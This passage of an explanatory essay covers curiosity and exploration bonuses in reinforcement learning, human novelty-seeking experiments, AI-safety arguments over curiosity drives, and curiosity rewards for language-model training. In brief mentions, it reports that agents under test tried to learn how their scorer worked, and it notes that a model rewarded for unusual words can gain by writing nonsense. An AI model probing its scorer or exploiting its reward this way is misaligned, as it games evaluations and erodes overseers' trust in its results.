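Random network distillation did poorly with the button even though it makes no forecasts, because a television with thousands of different pictures can keep showing unfamiliar ones for a very long time. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, agents using random network distillation on the patterns finished with an error of 6.84, almost as high as that of agents rewarded for error. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an agent with this bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television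 as an agent that works towards a goal without such a bonus.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues begin with a bet on a hidden roll of a die. You bet on 6 and lose. You couldn't have predicted this, but you can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, and under the rules any of those numbers means you lose. Your failure to predict the result therefore doesn't mean you have anything left to learn about the game. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't explain the loss even afterwards, and could learn from more bets.

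Their agent uses one network to summarize the part of an observed outcome that was due to chance. A second network then reconstructs the outcome from the situation, the action and this summary. The agent receives a reward for any remaining error. With a coin flip, the summary can record "heads", which leaves no error and therefore no reward.

Keeping everything else out of the summary is difficult. If it recorded the whole outcome, the reconstruction would always be perfect and the agent would have no reason to explore. The researchers therefore also train the summary to be independent of the situation and the action, and add any remaining dependence to the reward.

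They added this method to BYOL-Explore. On Montezuma's Revenge with randomly repeated actions, the combination explored better than any earlier system, and without that randomness it did as well as BYOL-Explore alone. Unlike the method of Pathak and colleagues, this one can handle noise that the agent causes. It still depends on learning to separate chance from everything else. If predictable information gets into the summary, the agent will neglect things it could have learned.

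### Learning how much error to expect

Two recent methods return to learning progress and try to measure it more reliably. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compare the agent's current error with the average error that an earlier version of its model would have made. A second network learns to predict that average:

r(intrinsic) = expected log error of the earlier model − log error of the current model

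The average depends much less on luck than a single comparison does. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. They also prove that comparing single errors can produce a negative reward even when the model has learned something. In noisy tests, their agent explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher on Atari games than competing agents.

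Their proof assumes that the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, and the researchers say other cases are hard to analyse. Using the logarithm also means that tiny improvements can earn as much as large ones. In the invented corridor, each visit reduces the error by a tenth, so the reward would be about 0.105 every time, however small the error had become. A model's error eventually stops falling in practice, but until then the agent may spend a lot of time on very small improvements.

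Bhaskara and Wang's own method starts from a more ambitious reward. Every time the agent learns something, it would receive the total improvement in its predictions of everything it has seen so far. Working out that total at each step would take far too long, but over a whole training run most of the terms cancel. Suppose the error on one observation goes from 10 to 7, then to 4 and finally to 2. The improvements are 3, 3 and 2, and their total is just the first error minus the last. So each observation can earn

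r(intrinsic) = error now − error that will remain after training

The cancellation is exact only if the agent weights earlier and later improvements equally. The amount of error that will remain is also unknown in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it from the errors left after each round of learning. Rewarding raw error amounts to assuming that none will remain. Schmidhuber's one-step version uses the error left after one round as its estimate.

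In the grid, agents with a critic finished with an error of 1.86, compared with 2.35 for agents that moved at random and 1.74 for agents given the true noise level. The agents with a critic spent 71 per cent of their last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. The critic's estimate for the noisy squares came within 5 per cent of the true value by step 400, long before the agent had learned the patterns, because it is easier to learn that a screen is unpredictable than to learn a complicated pattern.

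Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only in this grid, where every square was either pure noise or perfectly learnable. They point out that the critic can correct an estimate that is too low, because the agent then returns to the noise and provides more data. An estimate that is too high may be harder to correct, because the agent would receive little reward for going back and might never collect the evidence that there was something to learn.

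Another method, in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), still covered a 256-by-256 grid when part of it was a noisy television. This is encouraging, but an agent can visit every square and still waste a lot of time in front of the screen.

### Why noise and difficulty look alike

An ideal curious agent would ignore prediction errors caused by randomness that learning cannot remove, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. It would pursue errors caused by gaps in its knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. But a wrong prediction does not by itself show which kind of uncertainty caused it.

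Burda and colleagues list several reasons why a prediction can fail: the agent may have too little experience, the outcome may be random, the agent may lack relevant information, its model may be too simple, or its training may have failed to find a good answer that the model could have given. According to the large-scale study, an agent with a poor model can get stuck even in a world without randomness.

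Suppose the coin on the screen isn't random, and a switch in another room determines how it lands. The screen looks exactly like a fair coin to an agent that has never found the switch. If the agent subtracts the "noise" and leaves, it may find the switch by accident, but it has no reason to look for one. Or the screen might show the output of a good encryption program. Anyone with the key can predict every digit, but without it, no practical method of learning will do better than guessing.

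Even with more data, an agent can't always tell whether a sequence is random. However long the sequence has looked random, it may follow a pattern the agent hasn't found yet. Mathematicians have proved that no program can work out the shortest description of every sequence, so no curiosity bonus can establish in every case that no pattern is left to find. An agent has to give up at some point, and any rule for stopping will sometimes make it leave too early or stay too long.

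A curiosity rule that rewards learning progress favours subjects in which improvement comes early and steadily. In the first hour, a beginner makes about the same progress on a page of Chinese as on a page of random marks. Someone may work on a proof for months without visible progress until the last day. An agent that left whenever its progress stopped would rarely get far in number theory, so curiosity driven by progress alone probably can't explain how people do it.

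Even a perfect test for noise would not prevent overshoot, because none of these repairs checks whether what the agent learns is useful. In the earlier example of endless novelty, the agent learned something every day it explored but still ended up worse off than if it had never explored.

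## Whether people get stuck as the agents do

The worst trap for the agents was a television with a button that changed the channel, and people also spend whole evenings changing channels. So people may not be immune to the noisy television, though many researchers have assumed they are because hardly anyone would watch static for long. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a similar trap for people in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*.

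### A maze made of pictures

The maze had 61 pictures, which the researchers call states. Three were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Each of the other 58 had three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another picture or back to the same one. Participants had to find any goal five times and earned that goal's value each time.

Six of the pictures formed a path to a goal. On each, one disk led a step closer and another led to a pair of "trap" pictures, whose only exit went back to the start. The third disk usually did nothing, but on the fourth picture it led into a random part of 50 pictures. There, two disks led to another of the 50 at random and the third led back to the path. The exit disk was in the same position on all 50, so leaving was easy.

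The path led to the same goal practically every time, with about a one in a hundred million chance of reaching any other. The researchers randomly set the value of each person's reachable goal at 2, 3 or 4 francs. Someone who had found the 2-franc goal had a reason to look for a better one, unlike someone who had found the 4-franc goal.

### How the random part separates three kinds of curiosity

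People might explore because they like pictures they have rarely seen (novelty), because they like results they did not expect (surprise), or because they like learning how the maze works (information gain). The researchers defined these rewards as follows:

novelty = −log p(picture)

surprise = −log p(picture, given the previous picture and the disk)

information gain = D(old estimates ‖ new estimates)

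In the first formula, p is the picture's share of everything the person has seen so far. In the second, p is how likely the person thought that picture was to follow that click. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it measures how much the latest click changed the person's estimates of where the disks lead.

In an invented example, a woman has made 400 clicks and has learned that a jump is equally likely to lead to any of the 50 random pictures. She can jump to one that she has seen twice, or step to a picture on the path that she has seen 80 times. With logarithms to base 2, the rewards are:

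| Reward | Jump to the rare picture | Step along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| Surprise | 5.6 | 0 |
| Information gain | almost 0 | 0 |

The jump is still highly rewarding if she seeks novelty or surprise, but she has almost nothing left to learn from it. A person who seeks information gain should therefore lose interest in the random part.

In a maze without a random part, all three rewards would lead people away from the traps and towards the goal. The same group had used such a maze in an earlier experiment with 12 people, reported in *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021). Participants needed 118 clicks on average to find the goal for the first time, whereas clicking at random would have taken about 10,000. Novelty explained their choices better than surprise or uncertainty did. But they had seen the pictures near the goal least, so seeking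 novelty was a good way to find the goal.

### Who kept going back

The researchers recruited 63 people, with an average age of about 24, through the website of a technical university in Lausanne. During the first search, before they had found a goal, people learned to avoid the traps but went to the random part more often as the search went on. Its share of their clicks rose by about 14 percentage points between the first and second halves of the search.

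In the four later searches, people whose goal was worth less took longer to return to it and spent more of their time in the random part. Both measures had a correlation of about −0.5 with the goal's value. The 2-franc group did not search any less as the experiment went on, though the evidence for this is moderate (3.7 to 1 for "no change" over "some change") because the group had only 21 people. Some members of the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random part, although they had already found the best goal and knew its value.

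Modirshanechi and colleagues analysed data from 57 of the 63 people. They excluded two who had not finished and four who had taken more than three times their group's average number of clicks, which the researchers regarded as a sign of inattention. Three of those four were in the 4-franc group. If they spent the extra clicks in the random part, the researchers may have removed some of the people who were most stuck. Still, 61 of the 63 found a goal five times, so the random part delayed people but rarely stopped them.

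People might also have wandered because they were lost. To check this, the researchers gave them a sheet of pictures at the end and asked them to draw the links between the pictures. At least three quarters of people drew each link along the path, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly. The sheet included one picture from the random part, and 28 per cent of people linked it to the fork where the random part began. Half of those people had never made that jump, so they had understood that the fork could lead to any of the random pictures. Nobody linked the fork to a picture that was not in the maze.

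The 2-franc group, which wandered most, drew slightly better maps than the 4-franc group, so confusion is unlikely to explain the wandering. But the maps show only what people knew after the fifth search, and some may still have been unsure of the way during the second.

### Why novelty fitted best

To find out which reward best explained people's choices, the researchers modelled each person as a reinforcement learning agent that seeks both money and an intrinsic reward. In simplified form, the probability of clicking a disk is proportional to

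exp(β₁ × expected money + β₂ × expected intrinsic reward)

The two weights, β₁ and β₂, set how much each kind of reward matters and how consistently the person chooses the better disk. They could differ between the 2-, 3- and 4-franc groups. One version of the model used novelty as the intrinsic reward, another used surprise, and a third used information gain. A fourth had no intrinsic reward, but started with a high expected reward for every disk and explored as the outcomes fell short.

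The researchers fitted each version to two thirds of the participants and tested how well it predicted the rest, then repeated this with a different third left out. Novelty was the best explanation for most people, with information gain second, and novelty also came first within each of the three groups. The same comparison on simulated people always identified the version that had produced the data.

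The main reason is that people's interest in the random part lasted. For *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that each sought only one of the three rewards, to get predictions before they had the data. The 2-franc group behaved like the novelty seekers and unlike the other two kinds of agent. The researchers suggest that people use novelty because it is easy to work out, since noticing that a picture looks unfamiliar is much easier than estimating where every disk leads.

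The model has 27 adjustable numbers, however, and is presented as a summary of the data that may not describe how people think. It predicted just over 40 per cent of clicks in the first search and over 60 per cent in the fifth, where guessing would get 33 per cent. Novelty was the best of the four candidates, but much of what people did remains unexplained.

Other evidence shows that novelty can outweigh money. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv in which people chose between a familiar option that paid off half the time and a new one that past experience suggested would pay off only a fifth of the time. They chose the new option in more than 40 per cent of trials.

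### Whether the wandering was a mistake

The 2-franc group had a good reason to explore. The researchers had told them about two better goals, but not that these were practically out of reach, and a large area full of unfamiliar pictures was an obvious place to look. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that it was rational to keep searching, and argue only that people searched the random part too much. Whether they did depends on how likely finding a better goal seemed to them, which the researchers did not ask.

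The stakes were also low. Someone who found the 4-franc goal instead of the 2-franc goal in every search after the first would have earned only 8 francs more. Wandering took time but no money, and people might have gone straight to the goal if each click had cost them money.

The 4-franc group is therefore the best evidence that people can get distracted as the agents do. They had nothing to gain from the random part, but some went there anyway. After the exclusions the group had 17 people, too few to show how common this is. Some may also have enjoyed the pictures, so the experiment can't show that they were wasting their time by their own standards.

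### People who follow their own progress

Other experiments have found that people pay attention to learning progress, which should protect them from a noisy television. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 people played with three cartoon characters that hid behind a hedge. Players guessed where a character would come out, saw the answer, and could switch to another character at any time. Good guesses earned no reward. One character's position varied a lot around a fairly stable spot, another stayed close to a spot that often moved, and the third was in between.

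The researchers used a mathematical model of learning to estimate each player's progress from one guess to the next. A rise in progress of one standard deviation made a player about 12 per cent less likely to leave a character. When players switched, they preferred characters that were less familiar or on which they expected more progress. A one-standard-deviation difference in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress, but the effect of novelty weakened as the game went on. Players never got better at predicting the noisiest character, and it was the one they liked least. The same team later found that novelty and progress also guided 102 four-year-olds in a similar game (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*).

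*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment with 382 people and four families of monsters. On each turn, a person saw a monster and guessed which of two foods it liked. In three families, the monster's appearance determined the answer, by rules that ranged from easy to hard. In the fourth, the answer was random. After some practice with each family, people were free to choose which family to see on each of 250 turns.

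A model that took account of both success and progress fitted people's choices better than a model with only one of them:

value of a family = w₁ × recent share correct + w₂ × recent progress

The researchers compared people who mainly followed progress with people who mainly sought out whatever they were getting wrong. Sixty-four per cent of the first group mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of the second group, who spent more of their time on the random family.

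But the experiment also shows how people can get stuck. Ten and colleagues told about half of the participants to learn as much as they could about all the families, because there would be a test. These people chose the random family 37 per cent of the time, well above the 25 per cent expected from an even split. People who were free to do as they liked chose it 23 per cent of the time. The group preparing for the test learned more on average, but some of its members worked for a long time on a problem with no solution.

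### How both results can hold

People can follow progress only if they can tell they are making it. In the hedge and monster games, they made a prediction on every turn and immediately saw whether it was right. In the maze of pictures, they made no explicit predictions and got no score until they reached the goal. They could easily see that a picture was new, but could not easily tell whether they understood the maze any better than they had ten clicks earlier.

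An earlier experiment suggests that people are poor at judging slow progress. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search*, let adults choose among short games in which they pressed a key as moving dots crossed a line. People's estimates of how much they had improved at a game did not match their real improvement or their choices. Most people who were offered 64 speeds tried even the fastest, at which they caught only about a tenth of the dots. But people were selective about novelty, and when they could request a new pattern of dots, they did so mainly for games they already played well.

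The random options also differed in novelty. The random part of the maze had 50 different pictures. The random monsters varied in only two features, so people soon knew what they all looked like, and only the answers stayed unpredictable. Someone who seeks novelty would get bored with the monsters much sooner than with the pictures, so the two results are compatible even for a person who feels both drives.

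People also spent more time on the random option when they had more reason to expect a discovery. The 2-franc group thought a better goal might be somewhere in the maze, and people preparing for a test could reasonably think every family had a rule. Like the artificial agents, they could not tell from failure alone that there was nothing to find.

Novelty seeking may even be sensible in many environments. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity*, simulated agents with six different intrinsic rewards in many artificial environments. Information gain was usually best for discovering every place and learning how the environment worked. Novelty was best for visiting all places evenly, which helps if food or danger might later appear somewhere new. A combination of the two came close to the best result on every measure. Evolution could have given people both drives, and which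 one appears in an experiment may depend on the experiment's design.

To test this properly, researchers would have to vary feedback, the number of new pictures and the hope of a better prize in one experiment. They would also have to agree on how to define learning progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) propose counting any change in error as progress, whether it is a rise or a fall, and say that new experiments are needed to decide between the definitions.

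### Feeds, games and slot machines

Modirshanechi and colleagues compare clicking in the random part of their experiment to scrolling through short videos on social media. In both, a person can always get another unfamiliar picture with a small movement of a finger. They suggest that their results may help explain why people overuse social media, or keep weighing options when they should decide. This is only a suggestion, since nobody in the experiment used social media.

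Neuroscience News' *Our Innate Novelty Cravings Amplified by the Digital Age* makes a similar theoretical argument. It points out that digital technologies offer limitless novelty, take almost no effort to use and are available everywhere. It also mentions the sudden, unprompted urge to check a phone, which was not tested in the maze.

There is good evidence that people use social media more than they want to. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) ran a randomised experiment on smartphone use and found that people cut down substantially when they could set their own limits. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The experiment can't show how much of the overuse is due to novelty, because a feed also brings news of friends, approval from strangers and videos that software has picked to suit the viewer.

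Katy Tam and Michael Inzlicht (2024) came closer to testing novelty itself. In experiments with more than 1,200 people, participants switched between videos or skipped ahead in them to escape boredom, but this tended to make them more bored than staying with one video. If new clips were rewarding just because they were new, more switching should have been more enjoyable. People may instead switch because they expect the next video to be better, much as hope kept the 2-franc group searching.

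In video games, people seem to want more than novelty. Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023) studied tens of thousands of people playing Little Alchemy 2, a game about combining elements such as water and earth to make new ones. Players tended to choose elements that looked likely to lead to many further combinations. A player who cared only about novelty would have been just as satisfied with a new element that couldn't be combined any further.

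Slot machines are a poor match for the television with a channel button. They keep showing the same few symbols, so their novelty soon runs out, although each result remains unpredictable. They also pay out money, which is enough to explain much of their appeal. Antonius Wiehler, Karima Chakroun and Jan Peters (2021) compared 23 frequent gamblers with 23 other men in a game with four options whose payoffs kept changing. The gamblers were less inclined to try an uncertain option to find out what it would pay. The study was small and can't show whether gambling caused the difference, but it counts against the idea that heavy gamblers are unusually curious people who have found an endless source of surprise.

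## Whether a capable AI needs a reward for curiosity

People and software agents can both waste time on useless novelty, so a developer might prefer to build an AI system without curiosity. This would work only if the system could still find out what it needs to know. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether it could, and the answer depends partly on what they mean by curiosity. An AI with terminal curiosity would study a lock even if it never had to open one, while an AI with instrumental curiosity would study it only if that might help it achieve another goal.

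### Doing the work of curiosity by calculation

Soares (2023), in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, separates three things people call curiosity: a pleasure people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a way of behaving, such as noticing a surprise and studying it until it makes sense. He expects a capable AI to need the behaviour, but he thinks it could behave this way without the drive or the pleasure. He makes the same point about survival. A robot can't fetch coffee if a truck has hit it, so it has a reason to avoid trucks even if it doesn't fear death.

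Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They suggest that an AI could estimate the value of information, which is how much better it can expect to do by finding something out first than by acting on what it already knows.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there earns it 21 units of reward. A nearby bush has a 10 per cent chance of being better, but moving loses it 5 units. To finish the calculation, we can assume that each meal or move takes a day, that a good bush provides 60 units a day and a bad one nothing, and that the caterpillar can tell which it is on arrival. If the bush is bad, the caterpillar goes back to the weed.

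| | 10 days left | 30 days left |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the weed | 210 | 630 |
| Goes, and the bush is good | 535 | 1,735 |
| Goes, and the bush is bad | 158 | 578 |
| Goes, on average | 195.7 | 693.7 |
| Expected gain from going | −14.3 | 63.7 |

With 30 days left, a good bush yields −5 + 29 × 60 = 1,735 units and a bad one yields −10 + 28 × 21 = 578. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 693.7, so the caterpillar should go and look. With fewer than 14 days left, it should stay where it is. It can make either choice by calculating the expected yield, without being curious about bushes.

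Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information by how much it raises the reward that the best possible learner could expect. An agent may learn something from watching a noisy television, but that information has no value if it can't help the agent earn more reward. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value because it leaves a smaller area to search.

The value of an unexpected discovery is harder to calculate. Someone who digs up an odd patch of dirt out of curiosity may find treasure that no calculation would have led them to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could learn from past cases that odd things are sometimes worth investigating. It could then make a policy of always checking strange noises, and of digging up odd patches when digging takes little effort. It might even choose better than people, since students are often bored by the mathematics of lightning even though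 it is much more useful than stories about Thor.

Giving a capable AI a love of discovery has been compared to taking a drug that makes you enjoy opening car doors. You already open them when you need to get in, and if you enjoyed it too much, you might stand there opening and closing the door instead of driving to the shops.

This is a good argument that a capable mind doesn't have to value discovery for its own sake, but it is weaker as a prediction about the systems developers will build. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would most likely use calculation. But they accept that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring may develop drives of its own.

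They also suggest that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This seems to conflict with their argument that minds tend to protect what they already value. In their example, an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes refuses to become one that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have the same reason to keep its curiosity, and would give it up only if it wanted something else more.

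It is difficult to tell from an AI's behaviour whether it wants information for its own sake or only because the information is useful. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had tried to learn how their scorer worked, but an agent could want to know this only to improve its score. Researchers would learn more by offering an AI information it can't use, as they have done with pigeons.

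### A learner that knows nothing yet

The caterpillar can do its calculation only because it knows there is a 10 per cent chance of a better bush, and a learner that has just started doesn't know such odds. One reader of Soares's post objected that a superintelligence could make useful discoveries by planning, but that something must first make it that capable.

Byrnes makes a similar argument in *Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026. He imagines an AI trying to invent a better solar cell. If it already understands the world, it can look for surprises because experience has taught it that this helps it invent things, much as people force themselves through a dull book because they need what is in it. An AI that starts from nothing has no such experience, so he thinks it needs an innate curiosity drive early in training. Developers could probably switch the drive off later.

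Sorg and colleagues' simulations of birds support part of this, because a reward for exploring helped only the birds with limited foresight. But the researchers fixed each bird's abilities, so the experiment did not show that a learner outgrows its need for the reward as its abilities improve.

Byrnes doesn't think curiosity would be enough by itself. A curious AI might ignore people and forever study the shapes of clouds, or the endlessly complicated patterns produced by Rule 110, a simple rule for colouring rows of squares. Newborn babies seem to pay special attention to faces and speech, and he expects an AI would need something similar to direct its curiosity towards useful things.

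Byrnes would want to switch curiosity off because he thinks it harms alignment. If an AI found a man in a burning house and wanted both to save him and to learn how people behave when they are on fire, it would have a reason to delay. An AI that only wanted to save him would still look for exits and hoses, because finding them would help. When someone worried that an AI without innate curiosity might overlook a hose, Byrnes replied that a chess program doesn't need an innate love of its queen. AlphaZero learned to protect its queen because losing it usually loses the game.

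AlphaZero learned chess from scratch without a reward for curiosity, which counts against the claim that a beginner needs one. But every chess game ends in a result, and the program's designers added some randomness to its moves. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, random play hardly ever earns points. So a beginner's need for curiosity seems to depend on how often it would find a reward by chance.

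Switching the drive off may be harder than Byrnes suggests if the system has come to value exploring by then. Lidayan and colleagues describe a bonus that runs out by itself. The agent earns it by raising a running score for exploration, such as the number of different places it has visited. They prove that if the score can never fall and has an upper limit, the bonus doesn't change which behaviour is best in the long run. A real system might still keep exploring out of habit, because the proof covers what the rewards favour and not everything a system might learn.

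### Whether a drive to learn is unavoidable

Jacob Cannell goes further than Byrnes and thinks such drives are nearly unavoidable in a capable AI. The real world doesn't provide a score as an Atari game does, and a learner with a distant goal may wait a very long time for any sign of success. Whatever the goal, it usually helps to learn more and to gain empowerment, meaning influence over what happens next. He therefore expects capable learners to need a reward for curiosity, empowerment or both. He also considers these drives unsafe by themselves and would use them only to get learning started, along with something like altruism.

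The argument partly supports Soares. If knowledge helps with nearly every goal, an AI that understands this can seek knowledge to achieve its own goal. Cannell also needs to show that a learner couldn't discover this soon enough without a separate reward. That is plausible for an agent alone in a world where rewards are rare, but less so for an AI that has already read much of what people have written, including many accounts of how they found things out.

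A reward for curiosity or empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent learns what matters. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play mode keeps the display active, showing digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows.

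The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, so it loses no information by inspecting. It could even produce a display of its own by following the known rule. Viteri and colleagues prove that several common rewards nevertheless favour play. An agent that seeks rare observations chooses play if it has enough time, and so does one that seeks surprise, because the display keeps changing. An agent that seeks empowerment chooses play because its button presses affect the display. The proofs concern which behaviour earns the most reward, and an agent in training might behave differently. Still, they show that the noisy television is only one way a reward for exploring can fail to encourage learning.

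### What a kitten can't copy

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied to Soares that play and curiosity solve problems that animals have but machines often don't. A kitten has to practise pouncing because it can't copy a trained cat's brain, and its genes can't hold everything an adult cat has learned. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained neural network and adjust to its new body within minutes. Robot cats could also share their experience directly, so each would learn from what happened to the others.

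A population of robots that learn from one another could explore without any curious members. Each robot could act on one theory of the world until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the others could learn from the result. Robots could also learn from records of people, including many years of video of reckless stunts.

Branwen expects an AI to learn to explore when exploring brings more reward, just as it learns anything else. For that to happen, the world has to contain something unknown that the agent can learn and use. The agent also needs a memory and enough time left to benefit. A caterpillar with ten days to live, for example, doesn't have enough time.

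His account explains why a machine might need less curiosity than an animal, but copying can't produce the first trained cat. Something still has to lead learners to try things that none of them has tried. In the population of committed robots, the designers do this by giving each robot a different theory, so the exploring comes from how they run the population and not from a robot's reward. The limit on copying also means that an AI can rely on human records only for what people already know, and not for the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved.

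### Agents that explore for the reward alone

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether an agent could learn to explore without a bonus for exploring. They trained a small language model to choose among three levers that paid out with different, unknown odds, which changed every 30 rounds on average. They scored the model on a scale from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for always choosing the best lever.

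The agent scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for a well-known method for balancing trying new levers with using the best one so far. When the odds changed after every round, its score fell to 0.04 because nothing it learned helped in the next round. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens (the units in which it stores its actions and results) to 32 lowered its score to about zero. The same pattern appeared in a small grid where the agent had to find a goal and avoid holes. This fits Branwen's prediction that an agent will explore when it can remember and use what it finds.

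But the researchers trained the agent on records of random play, in worlds small enough for random play to find the rewards without a curiosity bonus. According to *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023), agents trained to maximise their total reward can also fail to learn to explore if exploring means giving up reward at first. The experiment with random play therefore shows that a curiosity bonus isn't always needed, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards that worries Byrnes and Cannell.

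### How language models learn

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the stages in which language models learn. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word). It doesn't choose what to read, so it doesn't need to explore. It also gets feedback on every token, which avoids the problem of rare rewards. Developers then train it on examples of good responses to instructions.

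Reinforcement learning comes next. For mathematics and programming, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write ones like the rest. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compares these rewards with the ones used to train the Go program AlphaGo, since both came from fixed rules.

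This stage tends to narrow what the model tries. Suppose it solves a type of problem with algebra nine times in ten and with a diagram once in ten. If it writes eight answers, there is a 43 per cent chance that none of them uses a diagram, and training can't reward a method that the model didn't try. If rewards for successful algebra raise algebra's share to 99 in 100, the chance of no diagram rises to 92 per cent. The model may end up using algebra every time, even for problems that need a diagram.

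Researchers call this entropy collapse, because entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its choices. To counter it, developers can make the model's choices more random or reward it for keeping them spread out. Yang and colleagues point out that these remedies mostly change individual words, so a model may reword the same solution many times without trying another method.

Reinforcement learning may also depend heavily on what the model has already learned. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) cites work in which some models got better at mathematics even with spurious rewards. This suggests that training brought out ways of reasoning the models had learned from human text, in which case the people who wrote that text had already done part of the exploring.

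### Adding curiosity to language models

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, give a model extra reward for answers that it finds surprising. They measure surprise by how unlikely the model thought its own words were:

B = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability that the model gave to each token before writing it. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r| ÷ κ, αB)

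Here r is the reward for being right or wrong, and α scales the bonus. The bonus is capped at 1/κ of the original reward, then multiplied by ω, which the researchers reduce during training.

In a hypothetical example, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, α and ω are 1, and κ is 3. The model gives each token a probability of 0.9 in its familiar answers and 0.5 in its unusual ones.

| Answer | Original reward | Reward with bonus |
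|---|---|---|
| Right and unusual | 1 | 1.33 |
| Right and familiar | 1 | 1.11 |
| Wrong and unusual | −1 | −0.67 |
| Wrong and familiar | −1 | −0.89 |

A new way of getting the right answer earns the most reward, and a confident mistake earns the least. The bonus for a given answer also shrinks as the model gets used to it. Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design* that this makes curiosity unusual, since most reward functions depend only on an agent's visible behavior and events in the world.

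Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a fairly small model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on four other problem sets. The hardest was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Test | Before training | Ordinary rewards | With curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1.5% | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.3% | 21.0% | 23.5% |
| Average of all four tests | 9.2% | 48.2% | 50.6% |

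The bonus added 2.4 points on average, compared with 39 from ordinary reinforcement learning. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of that size is less than one extra problem. The bonus helped more when the model had 16 attempts at each problem. With the bonus, the model solved 48.5 per cent of the 2024 problems at least once, compared with 41.9 per cent without it, as one would expect if it was trying a wider range of methods.

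The timing of the bonus also mattered. When the researchers kept it at full strength throughout, the average was 48.2 per cent, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then cut it sharply. This is what we would expect if Byrnes is right, but it only weakly supports his claim about beginners, because the model had learned a great deal from text before it received any bonus.

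The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Under ordinary training, that difference gradually disappeared.

### Nonsense as a noisy television

When a language model works on a mathematics problem, the only randomness comes from the model itself. As Yang and colleagues explain, its next situation is the text so far plus the token it has just chosen. But a model rewarded for unlikely words can earn more reward by writing nonsense, and Dai and colleagues limit that reward partly for this reason.

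Such a model may also not be curious in the usual sense, because it receives a reward for writing something unusual whether or not it learns anything about the world. The reward in *CDE* is closer to a teacher's encouragement to try unfamiliar methods than to the new sights a monkey gets from looking out of a window.

Other researchers have tried rewarding differences between whole answers instead of unlikely words. Dai and colleagues first tried counting how often the model had used each kind of reasoning, but their method put most answers into the same few groups, so the counts barely distinguished them. *ExTra* (2026) compares the meanings of answers by turning sentences into lists of numbers and measuring how far apart the lists are. Another method, EVOL-RL, rewards unusual reasoning only if it reaches the right answer, which removes much of the incentive to write nonsense.

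*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses a model's internal activity to judge how different its answers are. It concludes that deliberate exploration can expand what models can reason about, but leaves open how to encourage exploration without inviting tricks on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tries the same exploration bonus on such tasks, along with a usefulness bonus inspired by Schmidhuber's compression theory, and gives both a small weight of 0.1.

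A model that acts in several steps, such as searching files or using a website, can explore in a more ordinary sense, because it gets a new observation after each action. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises such a model for observations that add nothing to what it knows about its situation. This is closer to the curiosity of the game-playing agents, since the model has to learn about something outside itself.

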